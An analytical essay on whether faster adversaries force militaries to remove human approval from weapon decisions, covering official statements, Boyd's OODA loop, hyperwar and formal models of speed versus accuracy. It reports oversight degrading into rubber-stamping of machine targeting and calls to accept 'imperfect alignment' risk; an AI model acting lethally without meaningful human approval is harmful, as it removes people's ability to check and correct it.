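# Does a faster opponent force you to take humans out of the loop? The machine-speed argument for autonomy

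## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The tempo argument is the claim that when a rival's machines act faster than people can follow, a side must let its own machines act without human approval too, or lose. American defence officials have argued about it in public since at least 2016, and trading firms, defenders of computer networks and AI companies face versions of it. Its military form draws on John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a race between cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). The most extreme version is a forecast of hyperwar, John Allen and Amir Husain's term for war with almost no human decisions in the loop.

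In May 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, put the argument as a much-quoted question, which Paul Scharre reproduces in *Ground Robotics*, a slide briefing on military robots. Work asked his listeners to imagine that competitors "go to Terminators", meaning robots that choose and attack targets by themselves, while American machines still only help people decide. If the Terminators proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

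Work argues that the rival's machines may judge worse than people do and still win because they are faster. This tempo argument differs from two other arguments for autonomy, which need different evidence. The first is that machines may come to judge better than people. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reported that Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said at a roundtable in July 2026 that once AI does a better job than a person of deciding whom to kill, and one can be confident of that, "let the AI do it". The second is that communications may be lost, which Scharre lists beside speed as a reason to take people out of the loop. A drone that jamming has cut off cannot get a person's approval, however much time there is.

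A year later, Work told Breaking Defense (2017), "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit." Kendall went further. In August 2016, when he was the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, he warned an Army audience that others would automate firing and that the United States would suffer a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. He also questioned how long the teams of people and machines that Work preferred would keep beating machines working alone. According to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), a Pentagon spokesman quickly explained that Kendall had not proposed a change of policy. By December 2023, Kendall was running the Air Force and had dropped most of his hedges. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* quotes him as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

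### The memo of 9 January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent senior leaders and commanders a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and orders them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well what a system does matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth does not define the term or estimate either risk.

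Nearly everything Hegseth orders in the memo concerns buying and fielding. Each of seven "pace-setting projects" has a single leader, and the units that will take over its results must carry out a first demonstration within six months. The department's AI office must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where he wants "blockers" gone. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, written for defence contractors by lawyers at Holland & Knight, covers the memo and two companion memos of the same date, and the duties it lists concern data, purchasing, organisation and the pace of updates. Emil Michael, the department's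 technology chief, said the hurry was meant to match "the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth used the same slogan at SpaceX while praising the AI office's team, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The memo does not mention human approval before a weapon fires, and a force could carry out every order in it while still having an officer approve each strike. Two provisions come close to the question. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The other provision gives the waiver board power over department policy, which includes the American rules on autonomous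 weapons. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, the Obama-era version of those rules did not forbid letting computers make lethal decisions but required senior officials to review such designs more carefully. Hegseth does not specify whether the board may waive the review. Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first version of the rules, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that a human "in the loop" is not official US policy, although senior officers often talk as if it were.

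Critics and supporters alike tend to merge how soon an army fields a new system with how soon it acts on what it sees, though an army can be quick at one and slow at the other. Ved Shinde's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (Lowy Institute, September 2026) starts from Hegseth's speech about rapid integration and goes on to robots that fire on blockade runners and to the human capacity to step back in a crisis. The memo is good evidence that the American government accepts a race in adoption, but weak evidence that it has accepted the tempo argument about firing.

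### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine does not act until that person approves. For example, a banking app prepares a payment and waits for a thumbprint. In 2016, Kendall described a military example, an Israeli test tank that detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed the gun, then waited for someone to pull the trigger.

A person is on the loop when the machine acts unless that person stops it. The self-parking car, one of Work's examples in Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech* (2016), fits this definition if the driver keeps a foot near the brake. Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, and Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, can fire under this kind of supervision. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such defences.

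A person is out of the loop when a machine acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect. Work's example was a car that brakes by itself because a collision is too close for the driver to react. For those few seconds, he said, "you are out of the loop". A military example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and attacks radars it finds there.

These labels describe how a machine is doing a particular task at a particular time, so the same machine can move from one label to another. An Aegis crew facing a heavy raid can switch on an automatic setting, after which the system chooses which threats to engage and how many missiles to fire. General David Perkins, then head of the US Army's training command, pointed out that nobody can control an artillery shell once it has left the barrel, even if a school bus drives into its path. Few people worry about howitzers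 being autonomous in this sense, presumably because a person chose the target a few seconds earlier. Kendall raised the harder case of a missile that searches a few hundred square metres for an armoured vehicle and attacks what it finds. He asked whether that counted as meaningful human control but did not answer.

Moving a task from one label towards the next is delegation, which means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make or approve. In a conversation published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Work said that autonomy means handing over the ability to create courses of action and choose among them, and that operators' trust in the machine limits how much can be handed over (CNAS 2020).

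Machine speed means acting in less time than a person needs to understand the situation and approve the action. An airbag acts at machine speed because it inflates before the driver knows there has been a crash. The decision window is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment when a response can still work. For a driver, it runs from seeing the car in front brake to the last moment when braking can prevent a collision.

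A person can stay in the loop only if h + m ≤ W, where h is the time a person needs to understand and approve, m is the time the machine's own steps take, and W is the decision window. Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that protects warships, starts to track threats about two miles out, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Against a missile flying a mile a second, W is then under two seconds. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to something they see, and judging whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner takes much longer. If the ship detected the same missile at 60 miles, W would be close to a minute. Taking the person out, which sets h to zero, is therefore only one way to satisfy the inequality. Better displays and training can also shorten h, and earlier warning can lengthen W.

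The same reasoning applies to the person on the loop. In 2023 Kendall was willing to keep human supervision of AI in battle, but added that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose". A supervisor who cannot use the stop button without losing is effectively out of the loop.

### Five premises

Taken apart, the tempo argument has five premises, and its conclusion needs all of them:

1. The rival will act at machine speed.
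2. Speed decides the outcome.
3. Human approval is the slow step on one's own side.
4. Nothing but matching the rival's autonomy removes the disadvantage.
5. One's own automation costs less when it fails than slowness does.

Kendall's case for the first premise in 2016 was partly moral. He said that adversaries who worry less about killing innocent civilians "make decisions more quickly", and that software spreads easily, so they would have comparable autonomy and use it more ruthlessly. The first point is weak support for the premise, since a careless human commander is also quick. The relevant evidence is what rivals have fielded and how they use it. Scharre told Rodriguez in late 2025 that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front and that people remotely controlled most of them. A year later, Shinde writes that both sides there are rapidly deploying drones and interceptors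 with autonomous AI, but gives no figures.

Advocates of the machine-speed argument give the least support to its claim that speed decides the outcome. Kendall called time "the critical parameter on the battlefield", and CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), a summary of an essay by Scharre, traces the advantage of fast reaction back to Sun Tzu. Formal models, wargames, laboratory experiments and the history of past wars can all test the claim, but only if they allow for the possibility that speed doesn't decide the outcome. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a participant in four US wargames about future forces recalls that the value of speed was assumed in both doctrine and the games, when it should have been tested. Work's version is harder to establish because he supposes a rival that is faster but makes worse decisions. Testing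 it requires knowing how many bad decisions a given gain in speed can offset.

Whether approval is the slow step depends on the task. It was in Kendall's tank, where the machine had finished everything else. Work made a similar point about electronic warfare, the contest of jamming and counter-jamming, where he saw "no way" for a human to keep up with systems that constantly scan the spectrum and jam what they can (CNAS (2018)). But he also described the laborious staff process of assigning aircraft to targets, and hoped that a learning machine could do it faster and "allow the air combat commander to make quicker decisions". In that case the staff work is the slow step, and automating it leaves the commander's approval in place. The most direct evidence on this premise is the timing of real engagements in air defence, cyberattacks and the targeting of ground forces.

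The inequality above matters to Premise 4 because earlier warning and quicker understanding are alternatives to delegation. So are limits that people set in advance. Work imagined telling the machine "here are the parameters of your initial response" and keeping the rest for people. Perkins thought the Army could put far more autonomous weapons through the same process that now produces its rules of engagement. Both accept some delegation but refuse to match a rival who sets no limits. Rivals might also agree to hold back. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but admits that he does not know how one would impose it. The evidence for judging these alternatives is the record of supervised defences and past arms agreements.

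Hegseth's sentence about "imperfect alignment" states the fifth premise as an instruction. The evidence on this premise comes from accidents, and Scharre's slides list two: the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped send US share prices down and back up within minutes. The advocates of speed disagree about testing more than their shared slogans suggest. Work saw the Pentagon's slow operational tests as part of the solution, the stage at which "you convince yourself that the machines will do exactly what you expect". Kendall made confidence from testing a condition of delegation. Hegseth counts obstacles in testing among the things a wartime department must clear away.

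### Three strengths of the claim

The premises tend to be true or false together, in large part because of the length of the decision window. The size of the contest the claim is about therefore matters.

The weakest version of the claim covers a single engagement that lasts seconds. When a rocket-propelled grenade flies at an armoured vehicle, an automatic system can fire a countermeasure before the crew is aware of the threat, as Scharre writes in CNAS's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020). According to Work, people would have to rely on machines in missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber "because you're going to fight those fights at machine speeds". Few military planners dispute this version, and navies have acted on it for decades. Premise 5 can still fail here, because such systems have made false engagements, meaning they attacked something that was not a threat.

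A stronger claim is that the side with faster decisions will win a whole campaign, over weeks or months of fighting. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) describes success as coming down to faster "algorithmically aided decisions", which could still be made by a person. Kendall's 2023 statement leaves no room for that. In January 2025 he expected the side with the best AI to win the wars of 2050, but he told DefenseScoop (2025) that the hardest thing to work out would be how people and machines share the decisions. Scharre pictures today's limited automatic defence growing until swarms fight along a whole front while commanders watch like coaches on the sidelines, which he expects to take decades. Evidence from missile defence is not enough to support the claim about campaigns, because commanders have hours to make many campaign decisions, and the pace depends partly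 on trucks, ammunition and weather.

The strongest version of the claim is that a whole state or company must hand over wide authority to AI, or adopt AI before it is ready, because its rivals will. Hegseth makes the claim about adoption in his memo. Scharre's comparison with high-frequency trading, where firms had to go faster to keep up with other firms, also fits this version. For states, NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, printed a fictional scenario in which a machine tells American leaders that Chinese missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. The leaders are formally in the loop, but they hardly have time to read the message. However, 73 seconds is the time available to intercept the missiles or take cover. A nuclear strike would not stop missiles already in flight, and leaders could still decide on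 one later, until the attack threatened to destroy their means of retaliating.

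## Boyd's decision loop, hyperwar and their critics in military theory

American officers usually trace the premise that speed decides the outcome to John Boyd, but his own slides support it only in part. Boyd, who died in 1997, never wrote a book on the subject. From the mid-1970s he lectured with slides that he kept revising. Admirers passed copies around until Air University Press printed the August 1987 version as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), edited by Grant Hammond. The slides' bullet points leave a lot to be explained aloud, which is probably one reason people who cite Boyd disagree about how much raw speed matters.

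### The loop in Boyd's briefings

Boyd, a fighter pilot who taught air combat, began by asking what lets one fighter beat another. He concluded that a plane has the advantage if it can lose and regain energy (speed and height) more quickly than its opponent while turning more tightly. For example, a pilot with an attacker behind him can slow into a hard turn so that the attacker overshoots and becomes the target. Boyd called such abrupt changes "fast transients", and one of his examples was the American F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) quotes Boyd's rule from an August 1976 briefing: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

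Boyd saw the same pattern in the German defeat of France in 1940 and the Israeli raid on Entebbe in 1976. He concluded that a side should work at a faster tempo than its opponent or, "better yet", get inside the opponent's OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop. In this loop, a side observes what is happening, then orients itself by making sense of it using experience, culture and new information. Boyd treated the decision as a hypothesis about what will work and the action as its test. The side then observes the results, and the loop begins again.

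Suppose a defending pilot needs three seconds to observe, orient, decide and act. If the attacker changes direction every two seconds, each response fits a turn that the attacker has already abandoned. The defender then has to deal with the result of that wrong move as well as a new threat, so the errors accumulate. Boyd wanted the opponent to "over and under react" until his whole system fell into confusion. Richards adds that the changes must also be threatening, since a harmless change gives the opponent no reason to panic.

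Boyd advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the opponent's. His slides on stretching the opponent's time include decoys, smoke, propaganda and attacks from unexpected directions, and he credits the Mongols with getting inside their enemies' loops largely by such means. This bears on the premise that a force can remove its disadvantage only by matching a rival's autonomy, because blinding or confusing a faster opponent changes the contest without handing any decision to a machine.

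Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". Someone with a bad picture of the situation looks in the wrong places and solves the wrong problem, and going through the loop faster only repeats the mistake sooner. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on Boyd's ideas, describes a side B whose loop is faster than side A's. A can follow B's thinking but B cannot follow A's, so A sets the pace and keeps the initiative. The example assumes A's better understanding, so it illustrates Boyd's claim but does not test it.

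In his June 1995 drawing of the loop, Boyd added arrows from orientation straight to action, labelled "implicit guidance and control". People with enough shared experience can act without stopping for an explicit decision. This is as close as Boyd came to removing the decision step, and it depended on people who trusted each other. He admired a German practice in which a senior officer said what to achieve and the junior chose how, with the right to object if the task looked impossible.

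Boyd also warned that speed without harmony leads to "confusion, disorder, and ultimately to chaos". He noted that cycles get longer from platoon to theatre, and that the faster rhythm at lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm at higher ones. In his briefing on command and control, he complained that the armed forces had responded to fiascos such as the failed 1980 rescue mission in Iran by buying more sensors, computers and displays. He proposed relying instead on "the implicit nature of human beings".

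The popular version of the theory is much simpler. INFORMS (2010), the American association for operations research, summed it up as "the shorter OODA loop always wins" and called it an over-simplification. It does have some basis in Boyd's work. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was still describing a straight sequence of four steps as late as 1989 and did not need a sketch of the loop until the early 1990s. Senior officers who admired him took away a lesson about time. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* opens with General Charles Krulak, a former head of the Marine Corps, crediting Boyd with the idea of "compressing time, using time as an ally".

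### From the loop to hyperwar

Hammond, Boyd's editor, recalls that Boyd was pleased when commanders and news anchors credited the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War to getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. Thirty years later the phrase had become a standard way to talk about AI. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) lists American concepts for linking sensors and commanders that are centred on the loop. He also cites a December 2017 article co-written by Amir Husain among those predicting that AI will one day have authority to make lethal decisions much faster than people can.

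Husain, an AI entrepreneur, and Allen, a retired Marine general, coined the word hyperwar in the same year. Some Chinese military writers speak of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with combat. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites researchers writing in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, who expect AI to automate the loop for commanding autonomous weapons. They also expect machines to replace human observation, judgment, prediction and action more broadly. Their article is evidence of what Chinese officers read about and discuss, but it is little evidence of what China has fielded.

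The hyperwar argument starts from the fact that sensors, computers and missiles get faster while a person's time to understand and approve stays roughly the same. If approval takes ten seconds, removing the person makes the cycle 1.2 times as fast when the machine's steps take 50 seconds, and six times as fast when they take two. Meanwhile, machines learn to do each of Boyd's steps, including deciding what to do. A side without people in the cycle can then act several times before its opponent approves anything, and on the popular reading of Boyd the slower side loses control of events. Each side expects this, so it takes its own people out or fears that the other will. Scharre's comparison with trading firms explains why this can continue even if nobody wants the result.

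Most of these steps are plausible for some tasks. The weak one is the appeal to Boyd, who argued that tempo wins because quick and ambiguous moves produce doubt, mistrust and panic in the people on the other side. "Terrain does not fight wars," he told an interviewer in 1981. "Machines do not fight wars. People fight wars." An automated defence does not panic, though an enemy can fool it. Against such an opponent, speed helps only because one's shots land first, which is a narrower advantage than the collapse of will Boyd had in mind. How much a shorter cycle helps in that narrower sense is a question for mathematical models.

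### Duels and campaigns

The British officer Jim Storr challenged the loop by looking at how long army operations take. A division apparently needs about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so a full cycle should last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr inferred that armies observe, interpret and act continuously and make decisions only occasionally, so an opponent has no loop to get inside.

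Boyd's defenders can answer that his final diagram is full of feedback arrows and does not describe four steps in sequence. But Storr's numbers also weaken the tempo argument. Even if the steps did run in sequence, a machine that planned instantly would cut the 36 hours only to 24. And if divisions already beat the 36 hours by overlapping their work, with people making every decision, removing those people is only one of several ways to go faster.

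Daniels, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, doubts that the loop holds beyond the aerial duel Boyd devised it for. A fighter pilot has few inputs and an opponent with a similar plane and a similar aim. In a campaign, many people work through loops that differ in length and depend on each other, so false information in one can spread to the rest. Daniels adds that an enemy commander may be trying to decide different things. A side that rushes through its own loop may lose track of what the enemy is doing and miss the best time to act.

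These objections are reasoned but not backed by measurements, and Daniels words them cautiously. They count against Kendall's claim about whole wars but not against the argument for speed in a duel, and a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile is much closer to a duel than to a campaign.

Johnson reports that critics find Boyd's loop too abstract to falsify and of little use for nuclear crises or insurgencies. Defenders, including Boyd's Dutch interpreter Frans Osinga, reply that the loop was a helpful analogy for how commanders adapt and that Boyd never meant it as a tested model of war. That reply is fair, but it means the loop can't be used as evidence that the faster side wins.

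### What machine learning speeds up

Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, accepts that machine learning can speed up the first part of the loop by finding patterns in satellite images, sorting open-source intelligence and helping with navigation and supply. But he denies that this amounts to orientation. Machine-learning programs infer from past examples, whereas an enemy reacts to what one does and changes the rules if he can. There are almost no past examples of a nuclear crisis, so a program would have to learn from invented simulations. Patterns in data also cannot settle how many soldiers' lives an aim is worth, or when to sue for peace.

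Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose work both Johnson and Daniels cite, make a related argument from economics. By making prediction easier, AI makes the things used alongside it more valuable, above all good data and human judgment about which outcomes to want. On this view, more automation in the observing stage creates more work for commanders. But people can exercise some of that judgment in advance, as Work proposed, so it does not follow that the commander must be present at the instant of firing.

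Johnson overstates his case in places. He says that AI cannot reliably even complement people in understanding a strategic situation, yet he describes several ways it might help commanders do so. He wrote in 2022, and his examples are programs that play the game StarCraft II or fly simulated dogfights. AI systems have since become much more general, so his claim that they cannot cope with novelty needs new evidence. His point about data holds up better, because there is still no record of nuclear exchanges to learn from and enemies still have strong reasons to corrupt sensor data.

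Johnson also explains why a person's formal approval may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, grows as a task becomes more stressful and hurried. A commander who adopts AI to save time may therefore end up approving whatever it proposes. Johnson takes this as a reason to strengthen the human role, but others draw the opposite conclusion.

### Acting on predictions

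In *Untying the OODA Loop*, Sam White (2026) describes how armed forces may be dismantling Boyd's loop as they try to speed it up. White, deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, sees the change in three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into one act of recognition, as when the F-35 fighter combines its sensor data into a single picture on the pilot's visor. Next, software moves from recognising what is happening to forecasting what the enemy might do. Finally, the forecast triggers the action automatically once its confidence score passes a preset level. White calls this "predict-act", and the person's role in it is to set the conditions beforehand.

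How sure the machine should be before it attacks depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let F be the loss from attacking something harmless, L the loss from failing to stop a real attack, and p the probability that the attack is real. Acting has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F / (F + L). The machine should hold fire until p passes 0.9 if a wrongful attack is nine times worse than a missed threat, but only until p passes 0.1 if the missed threat is nine times worse. This fits White's advice that commanders demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less in fast defensive fighting.

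The calculation is reliable only if p is accurate. White warns that an enemy can feed false signals to the sensors to provoke the response it wants, and that a system trained on past events may miss an unprecedented one. In his worst case, the systems of two nuclear powers react to each other's mistaken forecasts before any leader knows there is a crisis. He compares this to the flash crash of 2010. He proposes making a defensive posture or silent standby the default response to uncertainty. He also wants teams that try to fool their own side's AI, and unannounced exercises in which staff must reconstruct by hand why the machine recommended a plan.

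White's evidence that predict-act already exists is mixed. He cites Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. These systems predict where a missile will be a few seconds from now, which is mostly physics. His nuclear scenario depends on machines that predict what an enemy government intends, a much harder problem, and then act without approval. He gives no example of a fielded machine that does this. The danger is a reason not to build such machines, but his claim that forces are already far along the way rests mainly on missile defences.

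White may also have underrated what is lost. In a reply beneath the article, a reader who knows Boyd's work argues that a fused picture only improves observation. Orientation, the reader argues, includes noticing when one's own model of the enemy is wrong, and a confidence score cannot do this because it reflects training data and choices that people made months or years earlier. That seems right about Boyd, but his theory does not answer whether a machine could learn to detect such errors in its own model, which is an open technical question.

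### Human control as a pretence

Two other teachers at the Army War College, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, think that keeping people in the loop will fail in intense fighting, whatever one would prefer. Their article, apparently from 2024, takes its title from a scene in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and a friend must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, and they hide the unwrapped ones in their clothes and mouths. Their supervisor sees nothing wrong and orders the belt to go faster.

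Hill and Gerras argue that more sensors and more unmanned weapons produce more decisions, with less time for each. In their account, the decisions pile up for the people who must approve them. Those people can't slow the flow, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise. Some bundle many small choices into one approval, and others accept whatever the machine recommends or change its settings without permission. Officially a person is still in the loop, but in practice the machine decides, and nobody knows how the system really works because the staff hide their shortcuts.

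Their main evidence concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer said he gave each target about 20 seconds and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another described 36,000 more targets waiting. This is strong testimony that human approval can become a formality, and anyone who relies on a human in the loop as a safeguard has to address it.

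It is weaker evidence that a fast opponent made the review meaningless. Nothing Hill and Gerras quote suggests that the enemy's speed caused the 20-second reviews. The officers faced a long list of targets, which is a different problem from a short decision window. One officer spending 20 seconds per target would clear 36,000 in 200 hours. At 20 minutes each, the same list would take 12,000 hours, or 15 eight-hour shifts for each of 100 officers. An army can handle a long list by hiring and training more reviewers or approving fewer strikes, but neither would help against a missile two seconds away.

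Johnson and two War College teachers, Hill and Gerras, draw opposite conclusions from Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Perrow argued that small errors spread quickly through systems whose parts are complex and closely linked. Johnson concludes that this makes AI in command dangerous and human flexibility more necessary. Hill and Gerras see human improvisations as the errors that spread. Both can be true of the same system, and a commander cannot tell from Perrow's theory alone whether to remove the person or loosen the links by building in delays. Hill and Gerras hardly consider delays because they assume that a high-intensity war will not allow them.

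They conclude that AI with the power to kill without human intervention is "probably inevitable". They add that a machine designed to weigh the risk to human life might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only to support decisions. But this comparison changes both who decides and what the software is designed to weigh. Designers could make a decision aid weigh civilian deaths just as heavily and still leave the choice to a person.

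## Mathematical models of when the faster side wins

Robert Work worried in 2016 that a rival's machines might win by deciding faster, even if they decided badly. Simple models can show how much speed it takes to make up for bad decisions, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

### A race between speed and accuracy

Imagine that A and B fight until one of them wins. A acts rA times a minute on average, at random moments. Each action has a probability hA of winning the fight outright and a probability mA of losing it outright through A's own mistake. Otherwise it changes nothing. B has its own rB, hB and mB. (In the earlier inequality about the decision window, h and m stood for times, but here they are probabilities.) A wins if the first decisive event is a hit by A or a blunder by B, so

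P(A wins) = (rA·hA + rB·mB) / (rA·(hA + mA) + rB·(hB + mB))

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula. Machine A acts 10 times a minute, with a 5% chance of winning and a 5% chance of a fatal blunder each time. B, a crew with a person in the loop, acts twice a minute, with a 30% chance of winning and a 1% chance of a fatal blunder each time. A wins through its own successes or B's blunders, which together occur at a rate of 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52 a minute. Decisive events of all kinds occur at a rate of 1.62 a minute, so A wins 32% of the time, although it acts five times as often as B. If A's chance of winning with each action rises to 10% and its chance of a blunder falls to 1%, it wins 1.02/1.72, or 59%, of the time.

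A is more likely to win when rA·(hA − mA) is greater than rB·(hB − mB). Speed multiplies the gap between how often an action wins and how often it backfires. The poor machine has no gap to multiply, so its chance of winning approaches 50% as its pace rises but never reaches it. At five times B's pace, a machine needs a gap of only 5.8 percentage points to have an even chance against B, whose gap is 29 points. So speed can make up for a great deal of inaccuracy, as Work feared, but not for actions that backfire as often as they succeed.

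Much depends on the consequences of a mistake. If neither side's mistakes could lose the fight, even the poor machine would win 45% of the time. Most false engagements don't lose a battle, which strengthens the case for speed, but one that starts a war does far more harm than a lost duel.

The tempo argument says that B should respond by automating too. B's chance of winning in each situation is:

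| A's machine | B's approval comes in time | B's approval comes too late | B copies A's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 5%, blunders 5% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Wins 10%, blunders 1% | 41% | 9% | 50% |

If human approval takes longer than the decision window, it does not help B, and B wins only when A's machine blunders. Against the better machine, B then wins 9% of the time, and copying the machine raises that to 50%, so the tempo argument holds in this case. Against the poor machine, copying gains B nothing when approval is late, and it lowers B's chance of winning from 68% to 50% when approval is in time.

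When there is time for approval, B also has remedies other than copying. If clearer displays let B's crew act four times a minute instead of twice, with the same accuracy, B would beat the better machine 56% of the time, more often than if B copied that machine.

The model leaves out ammunition, learning and the chance to recover from a setback. It also treats pace and accuracy as independent, although people who hurry often make worse decisions. Wargames and laboratory experiments have tried to measure how much hurrying worsens decisions.

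Speed matters less when many fighters face many others. In the equations engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side loses fighters in proportion to the enemy's numbers and lethality. The side with the larger product of lethality and the square of its numbers wins. Shooting twice as fast therefore helps about as much as having 41% more fighters, and a force with half as many fighters as its enemy must shoot four times as fast to match it.

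### When to fire in a duel

A's accuracy was fixed in the race, but in many fights it improves with waiting, as a target comes closer or a radar track gets clearer. Games of timing model the choice of when to stop waiting. According to *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (2017), researchers at the RAND Corporation first studied them extensively between 1948 and 1952.

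In the classic example, two duellists with one bullet each walk towards each other, and their chances of hitting rise from zero to certainty. *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (2007) defines a noisy duel as one in which each player knows what the other has done so far. A duellist who fires and misses will therefore lose, because the opponent can walk up and shoot at point-blank range. If your chance of hitting is a and your opponent's is b, firing now wins with probability a, while letting your opponent fire first wins with probability 1 − b. You should therefore fire as soon as a + b reaches 1.

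Two equally accurate duelists should both hold fire until each has an even chance of hitting. If A's chance is always double B's, the moment to fire comes when A has two chances in three and B has one in three, and A then wins two times in three whichever of them fires. A's advantage comes from better aim at the same distance, not from firing sooner. A human check that makes the shot more accurate is like taking a few more steps toward the opponent before firing. It is worth the time until the two sides' chances of hitting add up to 1, and after that the delay helps the opponent.

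In a silent duel, neither player knows whether the other has already fired. If accuracy rises steadily for both, the standard solution is to wait until the chance of hitting reaches one in three, then fire at a random moment, with earlier moments more likely. Half the shots are fired before the chance reaches 45%. Not knowing whether the opponent has fired therefore makes it sensible to fire earlier some of the time, even though neither player has become faster.

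Pace also matters when a player can act only at intervals, as in *A Versatile Stochastic Duel Game* (2019). A side that can decide every second can fire closer to the best moment than one that can decide every ten seconds. But the advantage is in choosing when to fire, which includes being able to wait.

All these results assume that the target is an enemy and that one player's gain is the other's loss. Neither assumption holds in a crisis when both governments want to avoid war and a radar track may be an airliner. *Nonantagonistic noisy duels* describes duels without strictly opposed interests as largely unexplored in 2007.

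### Boyd's loop as an equation

Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group have modelled Boyd's loop mathematically. *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (Kalloniatis and Zuparic, 2015) represents each decision-maker as a clock hand that goes round once per decision cycle. The mathematics comes from the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, who used it to study how oscillators synchronize.

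Each hand has a natural speed, which is how fast the person would decide alone. Links to colleagues pull it towards the positions of their hands, so a team tends to stay in step. Links to opponents pull it towards a point a chosen distance ahead of the opponents' hands, which represents the wish to be inside the enemy's loop.

In their example, Blue is a hierarchy of 21 people and Red is a randomly connected group of 21, with 16 people on each side facing an opposite number. Red is slightly faster by nature (0.551 against 0.503), so without any interaction Red would eventually lap Blue. If both teams stay in step internally and Red seeks no lead of its own, the change in Blue's lead x is roughly

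dx/dt = (Blue's natural speed − Red's natural speed) + k·sin(aim − x) − k·sin(x)

where k, about 0.30 here, measures how strongly the sides respond to each other. The first sine term pulls Blue towards the lead it wants, and the second pulls Red back towards Blue. If the natural speeds were equal, Blue would settle at half the lead it aimed for.

Blue gets ahead here, although it is naturally slower, because it tries to and Red doesn't. Kalloniatis and Zuparic found that Blue did best when it aimed to be about 41% of a cycle ahead, which gave it an actual lead of about a sixth of a cycle. But when Blue aimed for about 47%, the lock between the sides broke, and Blue slipped behind Red before coming round again.

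This resembles Boyd's warning about speed without harmony, but it is weak evidence against hyperwar, in which one side would complete several loops for each one its opponent completes. Kalloniatis and Zuparic chose the sine function so that there would be "no advantage to continually lap the adversary", which rules out that possible advantage by assumption. Their result shows how large a lead one side can hold over an opponent who keeps responding, but doesn't cover an opponent who can't respond at all.

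In another run, both sides sought the same lead and the links between them were stronger. The Red members who faced Blue stayed in step with each other but fell out of step with the rest of Red, which eventually broke up into incoherent cycles. An army that automates its front line but leaves its headquarters at human pace might have a similar problem, though the model does not represent machines.

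Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020) added a third group, called Green, to the model in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*. They found that Blue could let Green get ahead of it by trying to stay too far ahead of Red. Their example was the war in Afghanistan, where Western forces fought the Taliban while training Afghan society to take over its own security.

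The models so far do not predict who wins a battle. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines the clock hands with Lanchester's equations. A side's effectiveness is the strength of its weapons, times how well its members keep in step, times (1 + sin x)/2, where x is its lead. A side level with its opponent fights at half its potential. A side a quarter of a cycle ahead fights at full strength, and its opponent can do no damage. The model assumes that a lead wins battles, so a win by the leading side in the model is not evidence for that assumption.

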